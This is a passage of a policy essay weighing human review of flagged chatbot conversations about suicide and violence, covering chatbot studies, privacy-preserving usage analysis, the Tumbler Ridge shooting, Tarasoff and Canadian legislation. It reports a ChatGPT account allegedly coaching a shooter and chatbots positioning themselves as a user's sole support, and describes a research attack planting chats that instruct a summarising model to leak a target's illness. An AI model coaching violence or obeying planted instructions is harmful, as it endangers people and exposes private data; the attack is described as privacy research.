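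In tests of long single conversations, the wider update improved safe responses by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others, according to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50 percent improvement could mean going from 40 safe replies in 100 to 60, leaving 40 unsafe, or from 60 to 90, leaving 10. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the notes.

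The notes reduce how much people see but leave another record of Hanna's worst moments. OpenAI keeps them "only for a limited time," which could mean a week or a year.

Assistants also have to handle users who don't want outside help. In Heo and colleagues' 2026 study for Nepal, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, a scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts to 17 chatbots in 2,550 conversations. The user declined each recommendation of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. The researchers counted how many refusals each chatbot received before it stopped recommending help.

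Every conversation included a referral, nearly always in the first reply. This looks better than earlier findings. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots spotted distress well but frequently failed to refer people to help. The results may differ partly because the scripted user was so explicit. Axios' *Study* (2026) also reports that chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk.

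After the user first refused help, the chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so through an average of 0.01 refusals and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. Neither extreme is obviously right. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but asked about safety in only 0.7 percent of its replies after the subject changed. GPT-5.6 Luna came closest to doing both. It kept recommending help through an average of 8.17 refusals and asked about safety in 90.7 percent of its replies after the subject changed.

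Chatbots that gave up sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's support. That may comfort Hanna for an evening, but it could also make it easier for her never to tell her sister. Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions in five model lines, and the newer version persisted less in all five.

The most useful result is that only 2 percent of the 8,818 chatbot replies urging the user to get help asked what was stopping her. The Koko trial suggests that asking this and then addressing the person's worry can get more people to a crisis service. Adding the question would cost almost nothing and would not expose anyone's chat. The approach still needs testing with chatbot users, because Koko used a fixed menu and a language model might give false reassurance about the police.

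The study used scripted refusals and accessed the models through a developer interface, without the consumer apps' extra instructions and safety layers, so Hanna's app might respond differently. Even a very good reply provides no way to check on her if she closes the window.

### Analysis of patterns across many chats

Staff can learn a lot about a system's failures without reading individual conversations. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) was an early system for doing this. A model extracts a few features from each chat, such as its topic, and leaves out private details. Software groups similar chats and drops groups with too few users. Another model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, and a final step checks for identifying information. Hanna's chat might become one of several thousand under "advice about stopping medication."

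Analysis like that described in Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) can reduce mistaken flags. According to the paper, the analysis showed that the company's existing classifiers sometimes flagged job seekers' résumés and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics, and missed some harmful translation requests. A company could look for similar errors in chats about song lyrics or grief and correct the software before it sends more of them to reviewers.

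The privacy is conditional, however, because Anthropic allows a restricted group of safety staff to trace a worrying cluster to individual accounts for further review. If they review Hanna's account, she faces the same exposure as in ordinary escalation.

Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026, after a pilot in which researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR designed studies of Claude use. The researchers received group descriptions and counts but no conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that a team at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed.

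*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports a stronger and more successful attack, run on a local copy of Clio with invented medical chats mixed with real ones from a public collection. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and planted chats that resembled the target's so that Clio would group them together. The planted chats also instructed the model that writes the description to reveal the illness. The attacker recovered the medical history from up to 65 percent of the target chats, and was almost never wrong when confident.

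Anthropic considers planting chats possible but far too difficult to be worth it, because an attacker wouldn't know the sampling dates and the chats would have to be randomly selected and pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial audit didn't test this kind of attacker, and that giving more outsiders access makes such an attacker more likely. Hanna's risk is probably very small today, but her partner already knows her age and some of her symptoms, so the information the attack needs isn't hard to get.

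Google researchers have built an alternative with a mathematical guarantee, which they describe in *Urania* (2025). It uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the published result. In the simplest form, for every possible result *R*,

P(*R* with Hanna's chat) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*R* without it)

where a smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. If ε is 0.5, no result can be more than about 1.65 times as likely because her chat was included. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* argues that Clio's protections, by contrast, rely on a model following instructions and are hard to audit. The guarantee comes from adding randomness, which can blur or hide small groups, and people in rare kinds of crisis may be in exactly those groups.

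The descriptions can also mislead staff. Anthropic warns that they sometimes "assume the worst," partly because the instructions favor clear descriptions of harm, so a group labeled as suicidal planning might contain many chats like Hanna's. Even accurate pattern analysis can't help her tonight, because it is designed not to single her out.

### Limits on what reviewers see and keep

When a person has to read a user's messages, the company can limit how much the reviewer sees. At Koko, for example, if the software was less than 95 percent confident about a post, three trained moderators judged it independently, taking 77 seconds on average. Each post was short and came from an anonymous user who had chosen to share it with other people. A private chat is harder to shorten, because the line that explains a joke may be fifty messages earlier.

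A company could show reviewers a few messages around the flag and let them open more if they record a reason. Suppose 1,000 flagged chats have 200 messages each, and ten messages are enough to settle 70 percent of them. Reviewers would read 7,000 messages in those 700 chats and 60,000 in the other 300, about a third of the 200,000 total. The reduction would be smaller if reviewers routinely opened the whole chat. Short excerpts could also make reviewers overconfident.

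Hiding the user's name from the reviewer has few drawbacks. A different employee could keep the record that links the conversation to the account, and use it only after someone decides to make a referral. Hanna's sister would still recognize the story, but a curious reviewer couldn't look Hanna up, and he wouldn't see the label "suicidal" next to her name on his screen.

Clinically trained reviewers should be better at telling passing thoughts from a plan, and a nurse might notice the abandoned medicine. No trial seems to have compared clinicians with other reviewers on private chats. Clinicians are scarce, so relying on them could lengthen the queue. Some may also have professional duties to report abuse or threats, which could make users say less.

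A fixed deletion date for the reviewer's copy would keep an old review from affecting Hanna later. In Kwesi and colleagues' survey of privacy controls, 46 percent of the participants who rated the option to delete a conversation had already used one like it to remove emotionally sensitive chats. Deleting her own copy wouldn't reassure Hanna much if a reviewer's copy remained. Deletion makes mistakes harder to investigate, so the company would have to finish appeals and quality checks first. It could then delete the conversation text and keep the decision and a one-line reason.

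Companies could also tell users after a person has reviewed their chats. Under US federal law, people named in a wiretap order normally learn about it within ninety days after the wiretap ends, unless a judge postpones the notice. A similar rule for chats would let Hanna correct a misreading, and it would expose reviews that helped nobody. It would also make more users aware that strangers read chats, so more of them might stay silent. Because a partner who checks her phone might see the notice, Hanna could choose in advance where it goes, and the company could delay it when it would endanger someone.

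### How the designs compare

The table compares each design with ordinary escalation. M marks entries based on measurements, some from other kinds of service, and R marks entries based on reasoning.

| Design | Privacy | Stigma | Silence | Delay | Quality of judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted contact | A reviewer still reads, after a warning (R) | A chosen person learns the label (R) | Probably less among people who enroll (R) | Review, then the contact's response (R) | Same reviewer, but the contact can ask questions (R) |
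| Review on request | The user chooses to be read (R) | Low (R) | Low (R) | None until she asks, and she may never ask (R) | She can explain, though some users' corrections seem untrue (M) |
| Crisis-line handover | Company staff needn't read (R) | Low if the call is anonymous (R) | Fear of the police deters some callers (M) | Only 21.8% were "very likely" to use a referral (M) | The counselor can ask questions (R) |
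| Better replies in the chat | No reader, but safety notes remain for a time (R) | A wrong note could affect later replies (R) | Low (R) | Almost none (R) | From 0.01 to 9.94 refusals sustained, depending on the chatbot (M) |
| Pattern analysis | An audit identified nobody, but a laboratory attack succeeded (M) | Low unless staff open accounts (R) | Low if users trust it (R) | No help in a live crisis (R) | Finds classifier errors but can overstate harm (M) |
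| Narrower human reading | Fewer messages read (R) | Lower without a name (R) | Notices could raise it, deletion could lower it (R) | 77 seconds for short posts (M), longer for chats (R) | Excerpts may mislead, clinicians may help (R) |

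## Do the costs outweigh the benefits?

Most designs that keep strangers out of Hanna's chat need her to do something, such as naming a contact or calling a number. Some people in danger will never do it, and the argument for escalation starts with them:

1. Some people in danger tell only the assistant.
2. Software can pick them out.
3. A person who reads what they wrote can then do something that helps.
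4. This help does more good than the reading does harm to all the other users whose chats strangers open.
5. So companies should have people read flagged chats.

### Two people who confided in ChatGPT

Sophie Rottenberg's death supports the first step about as well as one case can. NPR reports that months after she died, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry on her laptop. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it.

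Her parents chose not to sue, but her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, campaigns for changes to the industry. In a *New York Times* essay in August 2025, Reiley asked whether the chatbot should have reported the danger to someone who could step in, or insisted on a safety plan before continuing the conversation. She also suggested that her daughter may have hidden her worst thoughts from her human therapist because she feared a forced hospital stay. If so, she might also have hidden them from a chatbot that was known to report its users.

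Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' law firm, Edelson PC, describes their suit in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* as the first major wrongful death case against OpenAI. According to the complaint, OpenAI's software marked 377 of his messages as self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and nobody stepped in. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents asked the court to order, among other things, age checks and alerts to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. A company could send such an alert without an employee reading the chat, though it might want an employee to check the chat first.

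If the complaint is right, software can pick out some people in danger. But these figures come from looking back at one boy who died. They don't show how many other users' messages scored above 90 percent, and in the earlier illustration only about one flag in eight was correct. The two deaths also don't show how many people confide only in an assistant. Surveys find that many people hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians, but they may have told a friend or relative.

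### Whether reaching out saves lives

In a study published in 2001, Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom tested whether contact from a professional helps. They followed 843 people who had refused further treatment after a hospital stay for depression or suicidal thoughts, and sent a randomly chosen group short letters that expressed concern and asked for nothing. Fewer people in that group died by suicide during the first two years, though the difference later faded.

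In a World Health Organization trial, Alexandra Fleischmann and colleagues (2008) studied 1,867 people in five low- and middle-income countries who had come to emergency departments after a suicide attempt. Some received only the usual care. Others also had an hour's conversation and nine follow-up calls or visits over eighteen months. In that time, 2.2 percent of those who received only the usual care died by suicide, compared with 0.2 percent of those who also had the conversation and follow-up.

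These trials are good evidence that human contact can prevent deaths. But everyone in them had already been to a hospital and was contacted by a service they knew. In the WHO trial, usual care often meant very little care, so there was more room for improvement than there might be in a richer country.

A much larger American trial tested something closer to what a chatbot company might do, with discouraging results. Gregory Simon and colleagues (2022) identified 18,882 outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine questionnaire. They randomly offered some care management and others online training in coping skills, mostly through messages in a patient portal. Over eighteen months, about 3.1 percent of the patients with usual care harmed themselves, compared with 3.3 percent of those offered care management and 3.9 percent of those offered the training. The slightly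 higher rate with care management could easily be chance, but the higher rate with training probably wasn't, so offering the training may have done harm.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs has a program that, like escalation, begins with an automated flag followed by human review. A statistical model identifies the patients at highest suicide risk, and a coordinator alerts each patient's own clinician, who reviews the treatment and contacts the patient. In a nonrandomized 2021 study, John McCarthy and colleagues found fewer recorded suicide attempts among patients in the program but no clear change in suicide deaths.

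All these programs put patients in touch with someone, while OpenAI's reviewers don't talk to users. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that a person who intends to die must be "connected to a human who's trained in suicide risk assessment" and who can get them into care. Her point supports escalation only if a reviewer's reading of the conversation leads to a call from a trained counselor.

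As a rough illustration, suppose reviewers read 100,000 flagged chats, 12 percent of them from users with signs of suicidal planning. In a 2013 study by Simon and colleagues, about 0.3 percent of outpatients who had thoughts of death or self-harm nearly every day died by suicide within a year. If the 12,000 users faced a similar risk, about 36 would die by suicide within a year. Contact that prevented a fifth of those deaths would save about seven people, or one for every 14,000 chats that a stranger read.

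Many people would reasonably accept that trade if it involved nothing more than a discreet reading. But it holds only if help reaches all 12,000. If reviewers could arrange help for only a tenth of them, saving one life would take about 140,000 readings. And if one flagged user in a hundred got an unwanted police visit, there would be about 140 such visits for each life saved, even if help did reach all 12,000. Some of those visits would lead to the kind of hospital stay that seems to harm borderline patients. Whether the benefits outweigh the harms therefore depends more on what happens after a conversation is read than on the reading itself.

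No AI company appears to have published what happens to users after their conversations are escalated. Outsiders don't know how many received care, were hospitalized against their will, later attempted suicide or stopped using the service. A company could estimate the effects of review by comparing users whose scores fell just above its threshold for review with those just below, since the two groups should be nearly alike apart from the review. Following up with these users would also intrude somewhat on their privacy, but the company could ask for volunteers some weeks after the crisis. Until someone does a study like this, the claim that escalation prevents suicides among chatbot users rests on analogy.

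### What happened at Tumbler Ridge

The case that has done most to change policy involved violence against others. In June 2025 a young woman from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's software flagged the account for human review. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some thought she might really attack someone and urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account.

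She opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed her.

On February 10, 2026, at age eighteen, she killed her mother and her eleven-year-old half-brother at home, then five pupils and a teacher at the local school, and then herself. About two dozen other people were injured. Police already knew her from several visits to the home over mental health concerns, and The Wall Street Journal reports that they had once temporarily removed guns from the home.

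OpenAI contacted the police after learning of the attack. According to court documents described by CFJC Today, the FBI told Canadian investigators on February 15 that the company had found two accounts, and police read about the June review in a newspaper on February 20.

Canadian ministers then summoned the company to Ottawa. Two days after the meeting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the minister for artificial intelligence that reviewers had seen no "credible and imminent planning" in June. O'Leary promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of returning users, and added that the account would have met OpenAI's newer, more flexible criteria for referrals.

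According to the letter, the work on those criteria took place "several months ago," which suggests that at least some of it came before the shooting. If so, OpenAI might have caught the case by applying the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. The letter doesn't mention whether anyone tried. Rereading old cases would expose those users' chats a second time, but OpenAI had already judged the chats serious enough for a ban, and there would be far fewer old cases than new flags.

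Lawsuits followed within a month. The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026) reported the first in March. Seven families sued in California in late April, six days after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the families claim that OpenAI kept quiet because a referral would "set a precedent" for every user planning violence. In September, pupils, teachers and others who were at the school filed thirty more complaints.

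The September complaints also claim that executives in charge of public relations overruled the safety team. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, quotes a denial from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who said that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part. No court has tested either account yet. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI has asked the American court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. The province's premier, David Eby, supports the plaintiffs, and The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that the province intends to join them.

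In September, the magazine *Mother Jones* published what it described as the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, without disclosing its sources. The account, summarized in The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026), suggests that the chatbot coached her. If the account is accurate, the worst failure may have been in ChatGPT's replies, and a referral would have been a second safeguard against a danger that the company's own product had increased. A coroner's inquest will examine the role of AI, along with mental health services and how the shooter got her weapons, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

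### What one missed case can show

Knowing what happened later makes the right decision in June 2025 look obvious. In a 1996 experiment by Susan and Gary LaBine, people judged a therapist's handling of a possibly dangerous patient more harshly when they were told that the patient later became violent, even though the therapist acted the same way in every version.

We can't tell from the shooting where the threshold should be, because that depends on how many other accounts looked like this one, which the shooting doesn't reveal. Suppose 20 accounts a year contain chats as alarming as hers and one of the owners goes on to kill. A rule that catches the killer then sends police to 19 other people. If there are 2,000 such accounts, it sends police to 1,999 others. A society might reasonably accept even 1,999 fruitless visits to prevent eight deaths, provided that officers behaved gently and the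 visits left no damaging record, but it should know roughly how many visits it is accepting. OpenAI could supply at least a rough number, since it knows how many accounts it bans for violent activity.

A referral also might not have stopped her. Police had already been to the house and temporarily removed the guns. News of the chats might have persuaded them to do more, or they might only have recorded it. This uncertainty doesn't excuse the company, because a fair chance of preventing a massacre justifies a phone call. But people who cite this case to argue for a lower threshold usually assume that the call would have prevented the attack.

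Even one case can show that a user may be planning murder without giving reviewers a target or a date, so a rule that waits for those details will miss some killers. This case also shows that a ban doesn't keep a determined person away and may leave the company unable to monitor her. Some of the employees who read the chats wanted to call the police, so the software and at least part of the human review had worked. Flagging and reading more chats wouldn't have settled the disagreement over what to do next.

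### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

The families' claim resembles a famous one from half a century ago. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman when she returned from abroad. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers held him briefly, decided that he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her family, and Poddar killed her two months later.

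In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they conclude, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone. That might mean warning the victim, calling the police or something else. On confidentiality, the court wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." The law doesn't usually require people to protect strangers from each other, but the court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient.

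*Tarasoff* concerns harm to others because the victim never agreed to take the risk and can't protect herself from a danger she doesn't know about. Neither reason applies in the same way to a suicidal patient. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court refused to extend the *Tarasoff* duty to a psychiatrist who hadn't warned the parents of a patient who later killed herself. Therapists must still treat suicidal patients competently, which sometimes means hospitalizing them, but they owe that duty to the patient. OpenAI once made much the same distinction between threats, which it might report, and self-harm, which it wouldn't.

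Whether a chatbot company has a duty like this is unsettled. OpenAI doesn't diagnose or treat anyone, and it has hundreds of millions of users it has never met. But courts have recognized special relationships outside clinical care. California's supreme court decided in 2018 that a university has one with its students in the classroom. People can also be liable under American law for carelessness in a protective task they took on voluntarily, and OpenAI chose to review dangerous chats. The plaintiffs can argue that this user was no longer a stranger to OpenAI once trained staff had read her messages and discussed calling the police.

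If a company has to report only the threats it knows about, it has a reason not to look at its users' chats. A law could avoid this by requiring companies to look, but then they would have to monitor everybody. The duty might not even reduce violence. In Tarasoff, the case that led to duty-to-warn laws, the therapist called the police, and the patient later killed the woman anyway. Edwards estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised homicides, which is evidence against copying them, though it is only one study.

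If the suits move to British Columbia, *Tarasoff* won't bind a court there. The nearest Canadian authority is probably *Smith v. Jones* (1999), in which the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to disclose what a defendant had told him in confidence. The court asked whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the harm would be death or serious injury, and whether the danger was imminent. OpenAI's "credible and imminent" test is quite similar. But the court didn't decide when a professional is required to disclose a danger.

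### Current laws and bills

American federal law allows, but doesn't require, a provider of communications services to give police the contents of messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency threatens someone's life. By contrast, providers must report child sexual abuse material when they know about it, though they needn't search for it. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that companies should have to report violent threats as well, because "the only people looking at safety systems" also profit from them.

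New York and California now require operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for referring suicidal users to crisis services. Starting in July 2027, California will also collect yearly counts of these referrals. Neither state requires employees to read the chats or to call anyone.

Canada may go further with Bill C-34, which its government tabled in June 2026. According to *Bill C-34* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, large or risky chatbot services would have to direct users who express thoughts of suicide, self-harm or violence to suitable human support. Companies would also have to describe any procedure they have for alerting the police and disclose how often they use it. Penalties could reach 10 million Canadian dollars or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, with higher maximums for offenses. A new regulator could also publish guidance on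 when to contact the police, according to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers.

As summarized, the bill doesn't order companies to report anyone. But Luke Neilson, vice president of a civil liberties group called the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, argues in an *Epoch Times* article that its vague duties and heavy fines will push companies to monitor more and to send doubtful cases to the police. He reads the crisis clause as requiring services to refer the conversations themselves, perhaps even to the police, whereas the law firm says it requires them to direct the user to help. Parliament could settle this with one sentence. The answer matters to Hanna because, if Neilson is right, a stranger may receive her chat, when otherwise she would only be shown a phone number.

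The disclosure rules are useful but incomplete. Under the social media clauses quoted in Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34*, companies must report how many times they notified police, which agencies they notified and in what circumstances. They don't have to report what the police found, so even with full compliance the public couldn't tell a good referral from a mistaken one. The clauses also forbid a service from mentioning a police report when it tells users what it has done about flagged content. That can make sense during an investigation, but permanent silence would leave a wrongly reported user unable to contest the report. Canada's existing privacy law for businesses, by contrast, normally requires a company that discloses personal information in an emergency to tell the person promptly in writing.

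The bill was still in committee in early December 2026. Michael Geist, a law professor who testified there, complains in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) that it leaves too many issues to later regulations. Other proposals are vaguer. British Columbia's attorney general has asked for Criminal Code changes to make someone accountable for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney has promised that Parliament will deal with AI safety, but it wasn't clear to Karadeglija (*Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026) whether he meant this bill or another one.

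### Necessity, alternatives and consent

Opponents of escalation can accept that it sometimes saves a life and still object. Courts in Canada and Europe usually judge an interference with privacy by asking whether it serves an important aim, whether it helps achieve that aim, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm. These tests mainly bind governments, but they are a sensible way to judge companies too.

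Preventing deaths is an important aim, but the outcome data needed to tell whether human review helps are missing. The hardest question for a company is usually whether it has tried something less intrusive. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research center, objects that mandatory reporting relies entirely on a last resort that works only once harm is imminent, and doesn't address the design choices that might have prevented the danger. That seems right, since having an employee read a conversation in which a chatbot encourages a user's plan is a poor substitute for fixing the chatbot. But better design won't help everyone, and when a user has refused every offer of help, the company may have nothing less intrusive left to try.

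A law requiring companies to report conversations would add a constitutional problem. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026) argues that some responses to Tumbler Ridge could violate Canadians' protection against unreasonable search. It also points to a separate bill that would let police obtain subscriber information on reasonable suspicion rather than reasonable belief. With both kinds of law in force, police might receive a worrying chat without a warrant and then identify its author more easily than they can now. Geist's simpler objection, quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, is that Canadians would be reluctant to have Google "actively monitor emails and report on them." Unlike email, an assistant answers the user and can make a dangerous plan worse, so its maker has a responsibility for the conversation that Google doesn't have for an email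 between friends. That responsibility is a good reason to check the assistant's replies, but a weaker reason to report the user.

Companies raise some of the same concerns. Edelson PC disapprovingly notes OpenAI's warning that officers turning up unannounced might distress a young person. OpenAI had an interest in defending its decision, but the experience of American schools shows that the worry is real.

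Consent matters much less for threats than for self-harm. A user who plans to kill his ex-girlfriend can't reasonably object that he never agreed to a review, because he is endangering someone else without her consent. When the same objection is raised about self-harm, the usual reply is that a suicidal crisis distorts judgment, so someone who refuses a review at night may feel differently by morning. John Stuart Mill opposed nearly all interference with people for their own good, but he allowed an exception in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passerby may seize him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is time, Mill thought a warning should normally be enough.

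An assistant nearly always has time to warn the user, because it is already talking to them. It can ask Hanna what she means, tell her it is worried and offer to connect her with someone. If a reviewer reads her chat without her being told, all of these steps are skipped. A clause in the terms of service does little to change that, since most of the users Kwesi and colleagues interviewed had never read a privacy policy. Agreement given in advance to a specific plan, such as alerting a named contact, deserves much more weight. Asking the user plainly during the conversation does too, even if she says no and the danger later becomes serious enough to override her refusal.

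### Three users

Hanna has passing thoughts of suicide and no plan. The assistant can do almost everything for her that a reviewer could, starting with asking about the medicine she stopped. She hasn't agreed to a review, and a careless referral could let her partner find out what she said. Far more users have passing thoughts like hers than have a plan, so a rule that sent her chat to a reviewer would expose the private chats of a great many people. For her the costs clearly outweigh the benefits, and the company should keep employees out of her chat unless she asks for one.

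Marek, another invented user, is fifty-one. He writes that he has decided to die on Saturday and has finished the letters to his daughters. The assistant should still first ask whether he is safe tonight and offer to connect him with a counselor. If he refuses, the case for human review is strong, because so explicit a message is much less likely to be flagged by mistake, he could die, and there are still days to act. But review is worthwhile only if the reviewer can do something. Under OpenAI's stated practice of 2025, which kept self-harm cases from the police, a reviewer could only close the file if Marek had named no contact. Marek would then have lost his privacy and still be in the same danger.

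A company that wants to read chats like Marek's should therefore first arrange for a trained counselor who can write to or call him. Sending emergency services without his agreement is defensible if he is about to act and nothing else has worked, which is roughly the rule crisis lines follow. It is much harder to defend while a counselor might still talk to him.

The third user is a fourteen-year-old girl who writes that she wants to disappear and that she has started hurting herself. Her parents are responsible for her, and one of them is probably nearby, so a review can lead to help within minutes. Her refusal still counts, but less than Marek's. These are good reasons to escalate sooner than for an adult, and to tell her beforehand that it may happen.

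Yet alerting a parent could be a disaster if a girl is hurting herself because of what that parent does to her. If she only needed someone to talk to after a bad week, the alert could also teach her not to confide in anything again. Software that sends every flag to a parent can't tell these situations apart, so a careful human reviewer may be most valuable for a user like her. That reviewer would need the authority to alert another adult or a child protection service instead of the parent, and OpenAI's published process for parental alerts doesn't describe that option.
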